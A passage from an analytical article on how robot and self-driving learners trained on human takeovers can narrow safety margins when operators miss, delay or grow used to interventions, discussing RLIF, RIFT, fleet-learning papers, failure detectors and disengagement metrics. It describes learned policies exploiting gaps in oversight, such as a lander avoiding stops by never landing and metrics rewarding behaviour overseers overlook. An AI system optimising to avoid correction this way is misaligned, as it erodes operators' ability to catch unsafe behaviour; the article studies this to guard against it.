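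Finally, the learner in the model has only the clock and the takeovers to learn from. If an independent source, such as a distance sensor, added a penalty of 0.2 to every encounter that warranted a takeover, a driver with a catch rate of 0.1 would have the same effect as one with a rate of 0.3, and the gap would be 0.90 seconds instead of 0.35.

### Which takeovers go missing

In the model, misses are random, so the operator misses each due takeover with the same probability p, whatever the car is doing. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, point out that random misses act like a smaller penalty. The usual penalty of −1 averages −(1 − p), and 1 − p is the factor c in the time-gap model. Random misses therefore make safety count for less against speed, but they do not change which of two gaps looks safer. An engineer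 who knew the catch rate could correct for this by dividing the takeover penalty by it, which restores the gap of 1.50 seconds in every row of the table.

Misses confined to one kind of behaviour are harder to repair. Suppose a driver catches every short gap behind a car but only one in ten behind a motorcycle, and meets both equally often. Applying the model to each separately gives a gap of 1.50 seconds behind cars and 0.35 seconds behind motorcycles, with 5% recorded takeovers for both. Before any narrowing, the driver's overall catch rate is 0.55. If the engineer divides every penalty by that average, the gap behind cars grows to 1.80 seconds, although it needed no correction. The gap behind motorcycles recovers only to 0.65 seconds.

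The same problem arises elsewhere in machine learning under the name of positive and unlabelled data. Some examples carry a label, and the rest may or may not deserve one. In a takeover log, the takeovers mark unacceptable behaviour, and the silent stretches are a mixture. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, describes the chance of a label with a propensity score,

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1),

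where x is an example's attributes, y = 1 means that it deserves the label, and s = 1 means that it has one. For a takeover log, e(x) is the catch rate for behaviour of kind x. One of the survey's own examples is illness: whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on their income and on how severe the symptoms are, so medical records over-represent some patients. A learner that knows e(x) can correct for this. One that does not know it needs further assumptions, which the data cannot supply.

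Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labelled examples are often the more obvious ones. They found that allowing for this bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the labels had come about. This is encouraging, but a controller's mistakes also change the examples it meets next, which a classifier's normally do not. A car that has learned to follow motorcycles closely will have many more close encounters with them. The method also assumes that every label is correct, but drivers often take over for comfort rather than safety.

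An operator may also watch closely and still let more pass, because their standard has shifted. Suppose a driver has become used to gaps that are Δ seconds shorter than before. The driver now takes over in a fraction exp(−(m + Δ)/τ) of encounters, which equals

exp(−Δ/τ) · exp(−m/τ).

This has the same form as a catch rate of exp(−Δ/τ). A driver whose standard has moved by 0.35 seconds produces the same log as one who looks up half the time, and the learner narrows the gap by 0.35 seconds in both cases. A camera pointed at the driver would not detect the change in standard.

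Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, found that people followed the car ahead more closely after a period of automated driving. The 28 people in their analysis used a driving simulator, first following another car manually, then alternating between manual driving and automated stretches of about five minutes. The automation kept a gap of 1.5 seconds on some stretches and 0.5 seconds on others. The drivers' average gap in manual driving fell from 3.78 seconds at the start to 2.7 seconds after automation. The drop was 1.25 seconds after the 0.5-second automated gap and 0.9 seconds after the 1.5-second one. People who had spent the automated stretch on a touchscreen task showed the same change as those who were free to watch the road.

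Drivers did not seem aware of the change. They did not clearly agree on whether automation had affected their driving, and their answers did not match what they had done. The overall fall may partly reflect practice, because the manual baseline always came first and no group drove manually throughout. Practice cannot easily explain why the shorter automated gap had the larger effect, since Louw and colleagues varied the order of the two automated gaps.

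It is less certain that a driver's threshold for taking over moves in the same way. After the stretches with a 0.5-second gap, 84% of drivers disagreed that the automation had kept a safe distance, so they had not come to approve of it. Some shifts may also be acceptable. A driver who has learned that the car brakes faster than a person might reasonably tolerate a shorter gap, and an engineer would need a reason to overrule that judgement. However, Louw and colleagues' drivers carried the shorter gap over into manual driving, where the car's reactions could not help them.

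If thresholds do move, the controller can narrow the gap repeatedly, because the driver gets used to each smaller gap and takes over less. In the simulator, a one-second difference between the automated gaps moved the drivers' own gap by 0.35 seconds. If, as a rough guess, a supervisor's standard also moves by 0.35 of any narrowing, each change in the gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.5. A catch rate of 0.5 would then bring the gap down to 0.96 seconds instead of 1.15. The process settles because each adjustment is smaller than the one before.

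### Why avoiding takeovers leaves so much open

The time-gap model has only one number to choose, whereas a real policy chooses an action in every state, and many policies may be equally good at avoiding takeovers. Pronovost and colleagues study this problem for emergency stops, which halt a machine without showing it what to do instead. Their paper, now titled *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, pictures the available policies geometrically.

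The picture starts from how often a policy visits each state s and takes each action a there, with later steps counting for less. Call this frequency d(s, a), and let φ(s, a) be the probability that the operator stops the machine at that point. A policy's takeover cost is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. For a task with finitely many states and actions, the possible frequencies d form a many-sided solid, and I(d) is linear. Its lowest value is therefore on the solid's boundary, either at a single corner or all along an edge or a face. Every point on that edge or face is a policy that avoids takeovers as well as any other. Pronovost and colleagues write this set as D_min.

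When some policy can avoid takeovers entirely, D_min consists of every policy that never takes an action that could cause a takeover, either at once or by leading to a state from which the machine can no longer be sure of avoiding one. Takeovers thus divide actions into forbidden and allowed, without ranking the allowed ones.

Something else has to pick a policy from the set, and no rule for picking one is always right. Suppose a rule picks policy A from D_min, and B is another member. In some state, B must take some action more often or less often than A does. B is then better than A at a task that rewards that action in that state, if B takes it more often, or penalises it, if B takes it less often. Pronovost and colleagues call this result "No Universal Selector". They call takeovers informative when all the policies in D_min do almost equally well at the real task, so that the choice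 matters little.

The effect on D_min, the set of policies with the lowest cost, depends on why takeovers are missed. Random misses multiply φ by the same factor everywhere, so the set stays the same even if the operator misses 90% of due takeovers. If the operator never reacts to short gaps behind motorcycles, φ is zero in those situations, and policies that follow motorcycles closely join the set. The set also grows if the operator's standard is relaxed.

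If the learner is also rewarded for speed, the fastest policy that nobody stops will often be one that runs as close to other vehicles as the operator allows. When missed takeovers enlarge the set of policies that nobody stops, that limit moves closer to harm, and the speed reward favors following it. Random misses work differently, as in the time-gap model. They leave the set unchanged but lower the expected penalty for straying outside it.

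Pronovost and colleagues also derive a condition for takeovers to be of any use. To a first approximation, training on them brings a policy closer to the expert's if

Σ φ(s, a) [d_learner(s, a) − d_expert(s, a)] > 0,

which means that takeovers fall mainly on things the learner does more often than the expert would. Suppose a learning car spends 15% of its time at short gaps and an expert would spend 5%. If the driver takes over with probability c at short gaps and f otherwise, the sum is 0.10(c − f). It is positive only if c is larger than f. A driver who often interrupts comfortable driving and seldom interrupts close following would therefore lead the learner away from the expert.

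### The lander that never lands

Experiments with *Lunar Lander*, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land in a target area, show what a learner can do with a large D_min. In one set, Pronovost and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with fixed rules. They recorded an expert policy's flights and marked ranges, such as certain vertical speeds, that the expert never entered. The simulated supervisor pressed the emergency stop whenever the learner's craft entered a marked range.

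RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground. A craft that never comes near the surface has little chance to approach it at the wrong speed, so this policy belongs to D_min. The results also varied widely between training runs, as expected when nothing in the objective favours one member of D_min over another. In a second game, where a simulated animal has to run, RLIF's policy bounced up and down while creeping forward.

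This is the time-gap model with k set to zero. RLIF's reward contains no penalty for delay, so the lander kept far too large a margin. The experiment supports the view that an absence of takeovers is compatible with very different behaviour, and that which behaviour the learner adopts depends on the rest of its objective. It doesn't show that missed takeovers narrow margins, though a lander with a strong reward for finishing quickly would probably have kept too small a margin.

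Even the better learner's safety depended on which dangers the supervisor's rule covered. When the rule concerned only horizontal movement, the learner's failures were crashes into the ground. In another test, the researchers made the rule on vertical speed so strict that it would have stopped the expert too. The better learner then descended more slowly than the expert had, and sometimes circled back to try again after a failed attempt. Stricter supervision produced a more cautious approach, which matches the relationship between takeovers and margins assumed in the time-gap model.

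### Tying the learner to an earlier policy

That better learner was RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), Pronovost and colleagues' own method. It starts from a *reference policy*, an earlier policy that already knows something about the task, and penalises the learner for departing from it. The learner maximises

E Σ γᵗ [ −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)) ],

where t counts the steps, π is the new policy and π₀ the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when both policies would choose each action equally often. The weight ω sets how strongly the reference policy holds the learner back, and with ω = 0 the objective is RLIF's.

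In the lander experiments, ω was only 0.001. Under the researchers' approximation, this gives a penalty of 0.2 times the squared difference between the learner's action and the reference policy's. If a thrust setting differs by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the penalty is 0.05 per step. Ignoring the discount, twenty such steps add up to the penalty for one takeover. Departing from the reference policy can therefore reduce the learner's total penalty where it prevents a takeover, but not elsewhere.

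As ω shrinks towards zero, the best policy under this objective approaches the member of D_min closest to the reference policy. For any positive ω, the best policy has a lower takeover cost than the reference policy, unless the reference policy's cost is already the lowest possible. Both results hold for exact solutions, which training only approximates.

Silence can become a reward by accident if training treats an emergency stop as the end of the run, with nothing after it. When Pronovost and colleagues did this with the takeover penalty set to zero, the policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Longer runs gave it more chances to collect the objective's other rewards, so avoiding a stop had value even without a penalty. RIFT instead treats a stop as a break in the recording and estimates what the next state would have been worth.

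### Missed and late stops in the tests

For most of their experiments, Pronovost and colleagues used a simulated expert who judges single actions, much as in the original RLIF experiments. They then made this expert unreliable. At every step where a stop was due, the expert missed it with a fixed probability. The table gives the share of test flights that succeeded afterwards, with 95% confidence intervals:

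| Due stops missed at each step | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.58 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.31 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.20 ± 0.19 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |

With 99% of due stops missed, RLIF's success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.20, while RIFT's fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. RLIF's results at the miss rates in between are too uncertain to show a steady decline, and it did better at 95% than at 80%. The difference between the two methods is clear in every row. Since random misses leave D_min unchanged, RLIF's losses presumably come from learning from a weaker signal in limited training.

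If an expert misses 99% of due stops, and each step is decided separately, a craft that spends 100 steps in a condition that warrants a stop still has a 63% chance of receiving one. A driver who is reading a message, however, misses all 100. The test therefore represents an operator whose attention lapses from moment to moment, and it provides little evidence about one who looks away for a whole manoeuvre or never notices a certain kind of fault.

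Late stops did more damage to RLIF:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

At a delay of 32 steps, RLIF almost never succeeded. The penalty then applies to whatever the craft is doing 32 steps after its mistake, which may be harmless or even a recovery. Discounting carries some of the penalty back to the mistake, but evidently not enough. RIFT was unaffected at every delay tested because its reference policy already encodes how to land.

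Unnecessary stops hurt RIFT more than missed ones. Its success rate was 0.92 when unnecessary stops interrupted 80% of the flights that would otherwise have gone well, and fell to 0.61, about the same as RLIF's, when they interrupted 99%. A missed stop only weakens the signal, but an unnecessary one also ends the flight, so the learner never sees the later stages. A fleet whose operators often take over for comfort might have the same problem.

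No people took part in these experiments. Both tables count a flight as successful if it scored at least 200 points, the game's standard. Two landings can reach that score even if one was harder or closer to being unsafe. RIFT's steady success rate of 0.99 is good evidence that it still learns the task under poor supervision. The researchers also recorded average scores and how often the expert intervened, but none of these three measures shows the safety margin directly.

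### When the reference policy moves too

RIFT needs a reference policy that contains information that the takeovers do not. When Pronovost and colleagues used a reference policy trained only to avoid takeovers, RIFT did almost no better than RLIF. That policy landed about half the time, much like another reference policy with which RIFT had done very well. A random reference policy gave worse results than having none. With ω at 100, the learner stayed close to the reference policy and did not improve. At less extreme values, results were nearly as good as possible across a tenfold to hundredfold range of ω. The best value was higher when takeovers were less informative, so a fleet that notices its operators growing less attentive should hold its learner closer to the reference policy.

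The obvious reference policy for a fleet is the one it already uses, but that policy may have learned from the same silences. In the time-gap model, with a catch rate of 0.1, the learner would settle at a gap of 0.35 seconds without a penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.1(m − m₀)² for moving the gap m away from a reference m₀ of 1.50 seconds makes it settle at 1.11 seconds, and further rounds of training don't change that.

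Now let each round use the previous round's gap as its reference:

| Round of training | Gap with a fixed reference | Gap with a renewed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 s | 1.11 s |
| 2 | 1.11 s | 0.81 s |
| 3 | 1.11 s | 0.61 s |
| 4 | 1.11 s | 0.48 s |

Renewing the reference only slows the narrowing, and the gap still shrinks towards 0.35 seconds. Each new policy differs only slightly from the last, so a check that compares only those two could pass every update. A fixed reference avoids this problem, but it also resists improvements worth keeping.

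## What do robot and vehicle fleets do with stretches nobody interrupted?

Some robot fleets now judge uninterrupted stretches by *outcome labels*, which record whether a task succeeded regardless of whether anyone took over, instead of relying on the operator's silence. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had up to 96 robots practise the same task, such as packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Two other fleets treat uninterrupted stretches differently. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used ten robots for shelves, laundry and cardboard boxes, and *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used twelve for laboratory chores. All four fleets started from a vision-language-action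 model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

| Fleet | What people do during training | What happens to an uninterrupted stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 16 robots | Take over when they think a run needs correcting | It shares the run's reward: 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Yu and colleagues, up to 96 robots | Label outcomes, watch for safety and reset the scene, but correct nothing | The policy copies it if the run succeeded |
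| Pan and colleagues, 10 robots | Take over when a robot is failing or uncertain | It joins the takeovers in a shared pool of training data |
| Zhai and colleagues, 12 robots | One person watches and resets all twelve, and another takes over remotely | A second model cuts it up, and the policy copies the useful parts |

The ratio of people to machines is clear only for the twelve-robot fleet. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues report how many operators they had, so it is hard to judge how closely anyone could watch the machines.

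### What a reward for success leaves out

*Learning while Deploying* scores runs by their outcome, so the learner doesn't have to infer anything from the operator's silence. The reward is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 at every other step, with no penalty for a takeover. The human's actions are stored with the robot's, and the same final label scores both. If an operator overlooks a bad grasp that ruins the task, the run gets no reward, whereas RLIF would have given it the best possible score because nobody interrupted it.

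Rescued runs are harder to score fairly. If an operator takes over after a mistake and the task succeeds, the value of that success spreads back to the steps before the takeover. The mistake then carries little penalty beyond the lost time, so a policy could in principle learn to rely on rescues. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the longer tasks, a step earned full marks only if the robot completed it alone. The final policy averaged 0.95 across all eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations.

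The success label also gives very little information about how close a robot came to failing. A robot that carries a full glass two centimetres from the edge of a counter gets the same reward as one that keeps ten centimetres away, as long as neither spills it. The difference affects the reward only if the closer route sometimes fails.

But the reward does distinguish fast runs from slow ones, because Wang and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9999 per step, at 30 steps a second. At the start of a run, a success three minutes away is worth 0.9999⁵⁴⁰⁰, or 0.58, and one five minutes away is worth 0.41. The discount penalizes slowness, as k does in the time-gap model. On the long tasks, runs were on average 23.75 seconds shorter than those of the demonstration-trained policy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer hesitations and retries.

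A saving of 23.75 seconds makes a success about 7% more valuable at the start of the run. By the same arithmetic, a shortcut that saves this much time would still raise the expected value if it ruined one run in twenty. A shortcut that only brings the glass closer to the edge carries no penalty. Fewer hesitations could plausibly explain the saving, but the times alone cannot rule out that some of it came from smaller margins.

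Training should limit such changes because it ties the policy to a fixed reference policy learned from human demonstrations. The margins that the demonstrators kept therefore retain some influence. However, Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit safety modeling during execution as a limitation of their method.

The American company Physical Intelligence puts a direct price on time in π\*0.6, a robot policy that Amin and colleagues described in 2025. It learns from demonstrations, the robot's own runs and takeovers by experts using remote control. Its value function estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete, and a failure adds a penalty. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the method for comparison with their own. In their version, every step costs 1, and the learner looks 30 steps, or one second, ahead. Apart from a rescaling, it computes

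advantage = V(s_{t+30}) − V(s_t) − 30,

where V is minus the expected number of steps left in a run that will succeed. If the robot makes exactly the expected progress, V rises by 30 and the advantage is zero. If it takes a route that saves half a second, the advantage is 15. The learner marks the 30% of steps with the highest advantage as positive and the others as negative, and the robot is then asked for positive actions when it works.

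Steps from a takeover always count as positive. An uninterrupted step counts as positive only if it brings faster progress or a better chance of success. This test is much stricter than treating silence as approval, but a tighter route can still pass it by being quicker.

### Copying whatever succeeded

Yu and colleagues removed corrections from the main stage of training. Robots worked alone, and operators recorded whether each run had succeeded. The policy copied actions only from successful runs. When a run failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searched the successful runs for the ten stretches that looked most similar. The policy then trained on those stretches more often.

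With 96 robots, the success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Human operators controlling the robots remotely reached 75.0% by the same criteria. In a test with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with the search for similar stretches and 64.2% without it.

Copying successful runs favours safer behaviour, but only slowly if the less safe behaviour rarely fails. Suppose half of a robot's movements are tight and succeed 97% of the time, while the other half leave more room and succeed 99% of the time. If the policy copies all successes equally, the share of tight movements falls from 50% to 49.5% after one round. It takes 34 rounds to fall to a third. If the tight movements have not failed yet, their share does not fall at all.

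Even a large fleet may not encounter the failures it needs to learn from. In the main one-day session, 96 robots completed 9,834 runs. A fault that ruins one run in 10,000 would appear about once on average in that many runs, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

Searching by similarity may not help much with margins either, because the closest match to a tight movement that failed could be another tight movement that happened to work. Practising that second movement more often might make the robot more precise without leaving more room. This is an inference from how the search works, since Yu and colleagues measured success and did not compare margins.

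An outcome label can protect a margin if the definition of success includes that margin. Under Yu and colleagues' evaluation rules for arranging flowers, a run fails if the robot moves the vase by more than two centimetres, but moving it by 1.9 centimetres counts the same as not moving it. A run also fails if the robot makes no real progress for more than eight seconds. If operators used the same rules to label training runs, the labels discouraged the policy from moving the vase too far and from hesitating for long.

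Before this stage, the fleet learned from human takeovers with HG-DAgger, and its average success rate over five tasks rose from 36.3% to 81.0%. But adding robots stopped helping on two tasks and made results worse on a third. Yu and colleagues suggest that people's limited capacity to monitor and intervene, along with changes in the data, may be part of the reason. If so, operators watching more robots made too few useful corrections, even though the fleet didn't learn from their silence.

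Not every method called HG-DAgger treats silence this way. Pan and colleagues use the name for one of their methods, in which the learner receives the robots' own runs along with the takeovers and earlier demonstrations. From their description, the policy appears to copy uninterrupted stretches, much as it would under IWR. After three hours of training, it succeeded 94–98% of the time on the three kinds of task, and robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. These results are strong evidence of reliability, but they don't show whether the robots kept their distance from anything they could have damaged.

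### Two people and twelve robots

In *HELP*, a Floor Operator walks among twelve robots, resets their workspaces and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs help. A Teleoperator then takes control, seeing through that robot's cameras in a virtual-reality headset. Zhai and colleagues argue that watching many robots teaches the Floor Operator where the policy tends to fail, so they can set up scenes that provoke those failures. A driver supervising a single car can't compare several vehicles in this way.

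Watching twelve robots also leaves little time for each. Suppose the Floor Operator looks at each robot for one second in turn and never stops to reset anything. A problem visible for four seconds would overlap with a look only 5 times in 12, so without other help the operator would catch at most 42% of such problems. The Teleoperator can also monitor the camera feeds, and a takeover predictor raises some alarms, but an uninterrupted stretch in this fleet may easily have gone unseen.

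The predictor learns from the Floor Operator's calls for a takeover. Images recorded when the operator made a call are labeled as showing a robot that needs help, and images from normal autonomous runs are labeled as showing one that does not. If the operator misses a mistake and the run continues, its images can be labeled as showing a robot that does not need help.

This can lead a predictor to miss every instance of a fault that operators miss only some of the time. Suppose the Floor Operator notices 40% of near-spills of a certain kind. If the training examples keep the same proportions, 40% of these near-spills are labeled "needs help" and 60% are labeled "normal". A predictor that reproduces those proportions gives each one a score of 0.4, so with an alarm threshold of 0.5 it would never raise an alarm for them. The actual cut-off depends on how training balances the two kinds of example,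 but faults that people often miss will score lower than equally serious faults that they usually catch.

*HELP* passes the robots' own runs through another model, VLAC-CUT, so training the policy itself does not require treating silence as approval. VLAC-CUT estimates whether the robot is getting closer to finishing its task, and it cuts each run into segments in which the robot makes progress, recovers from an error, is idle, or causes a failure. The policy is trained to copy only the first two kinds.

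Cutting keeps the policy from copying its own mistakes, which a success label would not do. As the policy learns to recover from mistakes, more of its successful runs contain a mistake followed by a recovery. Copying such a run whole would teach the policy to make the mistake and then correct it. Zhai and colleagues saw the first part of this pattern after one round of training, when robots succeeded more often but took longer. After a second round, they were also faster. In the refrigerator task, which involved putting a beaker of liquid inside and closing the door, successes per hour rose from 10 to 19 and then to 42.

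Final success rates across the four tasks were 80–95%. With the same number of human recoveries, training on the selected segments as well as the takeovers produced a gain in successes per hour 1.20 to 3.43 times as large as training on takeovers alone. This improvement reflects both the extra data and the cutting, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

VLAC-CUT learned from recordings in which annotators had marked how far a task had advanced or slipped back, so it is partly independent of the Floor Operator's attention. It recognises setbacks less well than progress, so some harmful segments will pass as useful ones. Zhai and colleagues measured its *average precision*, which is roughly the share of flagged moments that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. It scored 96% for progress and 39% for setbacks, which are much rarer. The best alternative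 scored 22% for setbacks.

Even a perfect estimate of progress would not measure the safety margin. A robot that swings a beaker just past the refrigerator door gets closer to finishing its task, so the segment looks worth copying. If the faster policy also swings closer to the door, successes per hour will still go up.

### A detector graded by the people it learned from

The food-robotics company Chef Robotics has a similar detector for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) trained it to watch the robot and estimate twice a second how far the task has progressed and whether something is going wrong. One version learned only from mistakes that people had marked by hand on recordings. Another also learned from takeovers, which the robot's control station logs automatically.

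The takeover labels allow for human delay. A mistake counts as starting 1.5 seconds before the operator takes control, and the 3.5 seconds before that are left out because it is unclear whether anything was wrong yet. Moments well away from a takeover count as free of mistakes. Sa and colleagues tested both versions on 24 runs that neither had seen:

| | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeovers added |
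|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator reacted | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning time | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

In the last two rows, each version is allowed to raise a false alarm on 5% of the moments without a mistake. The improvement is large, and it came from labels that required no extra work. A detector that warns an operator more than two seconds earlier could prevent many mistakes.

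However, takeovers also defined the mistakes in the test, so Sa and colleagues point out that it measures agreement with the operator's decisions rather than with an independent definition of failure. They exempt the warning time, because its starting point comes directly from the log. But even the warning time can be measured only for mistakes that led to a takeover.

Such a test can score the worse detector higher. Suppose a robot makes 100 mistakes and the operator notices 60. Detector A flags only those 60, and detector B flags all 100. The test gives A a perfect score, although A misses 40 mistakes. The test also counts 40 of B's correct alerts as false alarms, so B's precision is only 60%. Training on the same labels makes a detector behave more like A. The reported scores don't measure how many mistakes the sandwich robot's operators missed, so the real detection rate could be close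 to 95% or well below it.

Sa and colleagues also used the detector to choose training data for the robot. Their baseline was a form of IWR that gave each step of a takeover nine times the weight of an ordinary step. One alternative gave zero weight to the robot's own steps when the detector flagged a problem. The robot then completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 under the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also stopped picking up ingredients it had already placed, which had happened four times with the baseline.

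This filter applied only to runs that contained a takeover. If the operator missed every mistake in a run, the steps in that run kept their ordinary weight. The detector could therefore skip the runs in which the operator was least attentive.

### Distance without a takeover

The British self-driving company Wayve used silence as a reward in an early experiment. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues taught a car to follow a lane from camera images, starting with an untrained network. The car earned a reward for moving forward, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was the distance travelled without a takeover. The car learned the task in a handful of attempts.

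This was a sensible design for one car on a short stretch of road with one person watching it closely. The reward is easy to collect and requires no map or list of driving rules. But it contains nothing about the distance to the edge of the road unless the driver reacts to it. If a driver warrants a takeover h times per kilometre, catches a share c of these occasions and takes over unnecessarily g times per kilometre, the average distance between takeovers is

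1 / (ch + g).

Better driving raises this distance by lowering h, and inattention raises it by lowering c.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, described a related use of silence in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that when a driver took over from Autopilot, the company's system checked whether the driver did so for convenience or because Autopilot had made a mistake. He also said that in finding the best path through a junction, for example, the paths without interventions were the right ones. That second rule treats silence as approval, at least for choosing a path.

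The interview records how Musk described the method at the time, not a technical specification, and Tesla has since moved to a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. His remark doesn't show whether Tesla still counts uninterrupted Autopilot driving as a good example, or whether it first checks that driving in other ways. Similarly, openpilot is trained on uploaded driving data, but that doesn't establish that an uninterrupted stretch counts as approval.

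Takeovers are also a public measure of progress. For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars with a safety driver to report their *disengagements* annually, meaning the times when the technology failed or the driver had to take control for safety. Companies and journalists often converted these reports into an average distance per disengagement. In a September 2024 product plan, Tesla promised a version of its driver-assistance software that would go about six times as many miles between necessary interventions.

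Limiting the count to necessary takeovers reduces g, the number of interruptions for comfort or convenience, but doesn't account for missed takeovers. Suppose one version of the software needs a takeover once every 1,000 kilometres, and drivers take over 90% of the times they should. The average distance between actual takeovers is 1,111 kilometres. The next version needs 1.5 takeovers per 1,000 kilometres, but drivers have come to trust it and take over only 30% of the times they should. The average distance doubles to 2,222 kilometres, although dangerous moments are 50% more frequent.

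Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in a 2020 essay that disengagements are a poor guide to whether a car is ready to drive itself. Companies test on different roads and have different rules for when a driver should step in. Disengagement counts can still be useful within one company if the roads, the instructions and the drivers' attention stay much the same. A sudden rise is worth investigating whatever the cause.

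Silence can also narrow a margin when a company uses the count to choose which software to release. Suppose the learning algorithm ignores uninterrupted stretches, but managers release whichever version has the longest distance between takeovers. A version that leaves smaller gaps will score no worse if drivers overlook them, and better if it also provokes fewer takeovers from impatient drivers. The release decision then favors behavior that avoids takeovers, as RLIF does in training. This follows from the arithmetic and is not a documented account of any company's release process.

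### What a field record would have to contain

The results from these robot fleets don't show whether missed takeovers have narrowed any margins. Their main measures are success, speed and the number of tasks completed per hour. All of these can improve because a robot has become more skilful, but they can also improve while it moves closer to the things around it. Disengagement counts have the same weakness, and they also depend directly on the driver.

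A useful record would start with the margin. For cars, this could be the smallest gap to each parked vehicle, recorded for every software version and compared on the same roads at similar speeds. If gaps vary from one pass to another with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, and the passes are independent, about 565 passes per version would give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 5 centimetres. Detecting the same change from collisions would take far longer.

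Gaps could also shrink because the car learned to steer more precisely or because its developers penalized delay more heavily, so a smaller gap alone would not show that silence was the cause. The record would also need to include the share of errors that operators caught over the same period, measured independently of the logged takeovers, and the weight that uninterrupted stretches had in training. If missed takeovers were the cause, gaps should shrink most in the situations that operators overlook most often, as with the motorcycles in the time-gap model.

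The most direct evidence would come from retraining the policy without the uninterrupted stretches during which the operator was known to be inattentive, while keeping the takeovers and everything else the same. For comparison, engineers could train a second policy on the same amount of data by instead removing an equal number of uninterrupted stretches when the operator was watching. If the first policy kept wider gaps than the second in the same test situations, the missed takeovers would be the likely reason.

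## Can the learner tell approval from inattention?

Most of the methods described so far give every ordinary silence the same meaning. A learner could instead model the operator as having several possible reasons for doing nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) built such a model for robots in *MILE*. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Someone who expects the robot to knock the jar off will probably take over, but might leave the robot alone if the jar were plastic. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do, how bad that would be, and how much effort a takeover takes.

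The model follows the decision step by step. In state s, the person has an action a in mind that they would take themselves. They also expect the robot to take some action a′, and must rely on this expectation because the robot doesn't announce its actions. They take over if their own action looks better than the expected one by more than the effort of taking over, η, with some random variation:

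P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − η).

Q is the value of an action, E is the average over the actions the person expects, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Statisticians call this a probit rule. It gives a probability of one half when the advantage of taking over equals the effort.

The learner doesn't know Q, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). A difference in value then equals a difference in log-probability, and the rule becomes

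P(takeover | s) = E_a[Φ(E_a′[ln π_H(a|s) − ln π_H(a′|s)] − η)],

where a comes from π_H, the person's own way of acting, and a′ from π̂, their mental model of the robot.

Suppose a driver would be ten times as likely to leave a gap of 1.5 metres beside a parked car as one of 1.2 metres. If η is 1, a driver who wants the wider gap but expects the car to take the narrower one will take over with probability Φ(ln 10 − 1), or 90%. The probability falls to 16% if the driver expects the car to move out in time, and to 24% if the driver expects the narrower gap but η is 3. In this model, silence can therefore result from a mistaken expectation or from the effort of taking over, as well as from approval.

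### How MILE learns from a silent step

MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also stands in for π_H because the robot should act as the person would. The other is the mental model π̂, which engineers discard after training. The two losses are

J₁ = −[ν ln p + (1 − ν) ln(1 − p)],

J₂ = −ln π(a_H | s),

where p is the predicted probability of a takeover, ν is 1 if one happened and 0 otherwise, and a_H is the human's action. J₁ averages over all steps and adjusts both networks. J₂ averages over the steps under human control and adjusts only the policy. The experiments gave the two losses equal weight.

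On a silent step, training can lower p either by raising the probability the policy assigns to the action the operator expected, which amounts to approval, or by shifting the mental model towards an action the policy already prefers. The second means that the operator expected something better than what the robot did, and the policy need not change. In the version for continuous actions, neither loss includes the robot's actual action on a silent step. Silence is evidence about what the operator expected to happen, which is a more accurate reading than is possible with Expert Intervention Learning or IWR.

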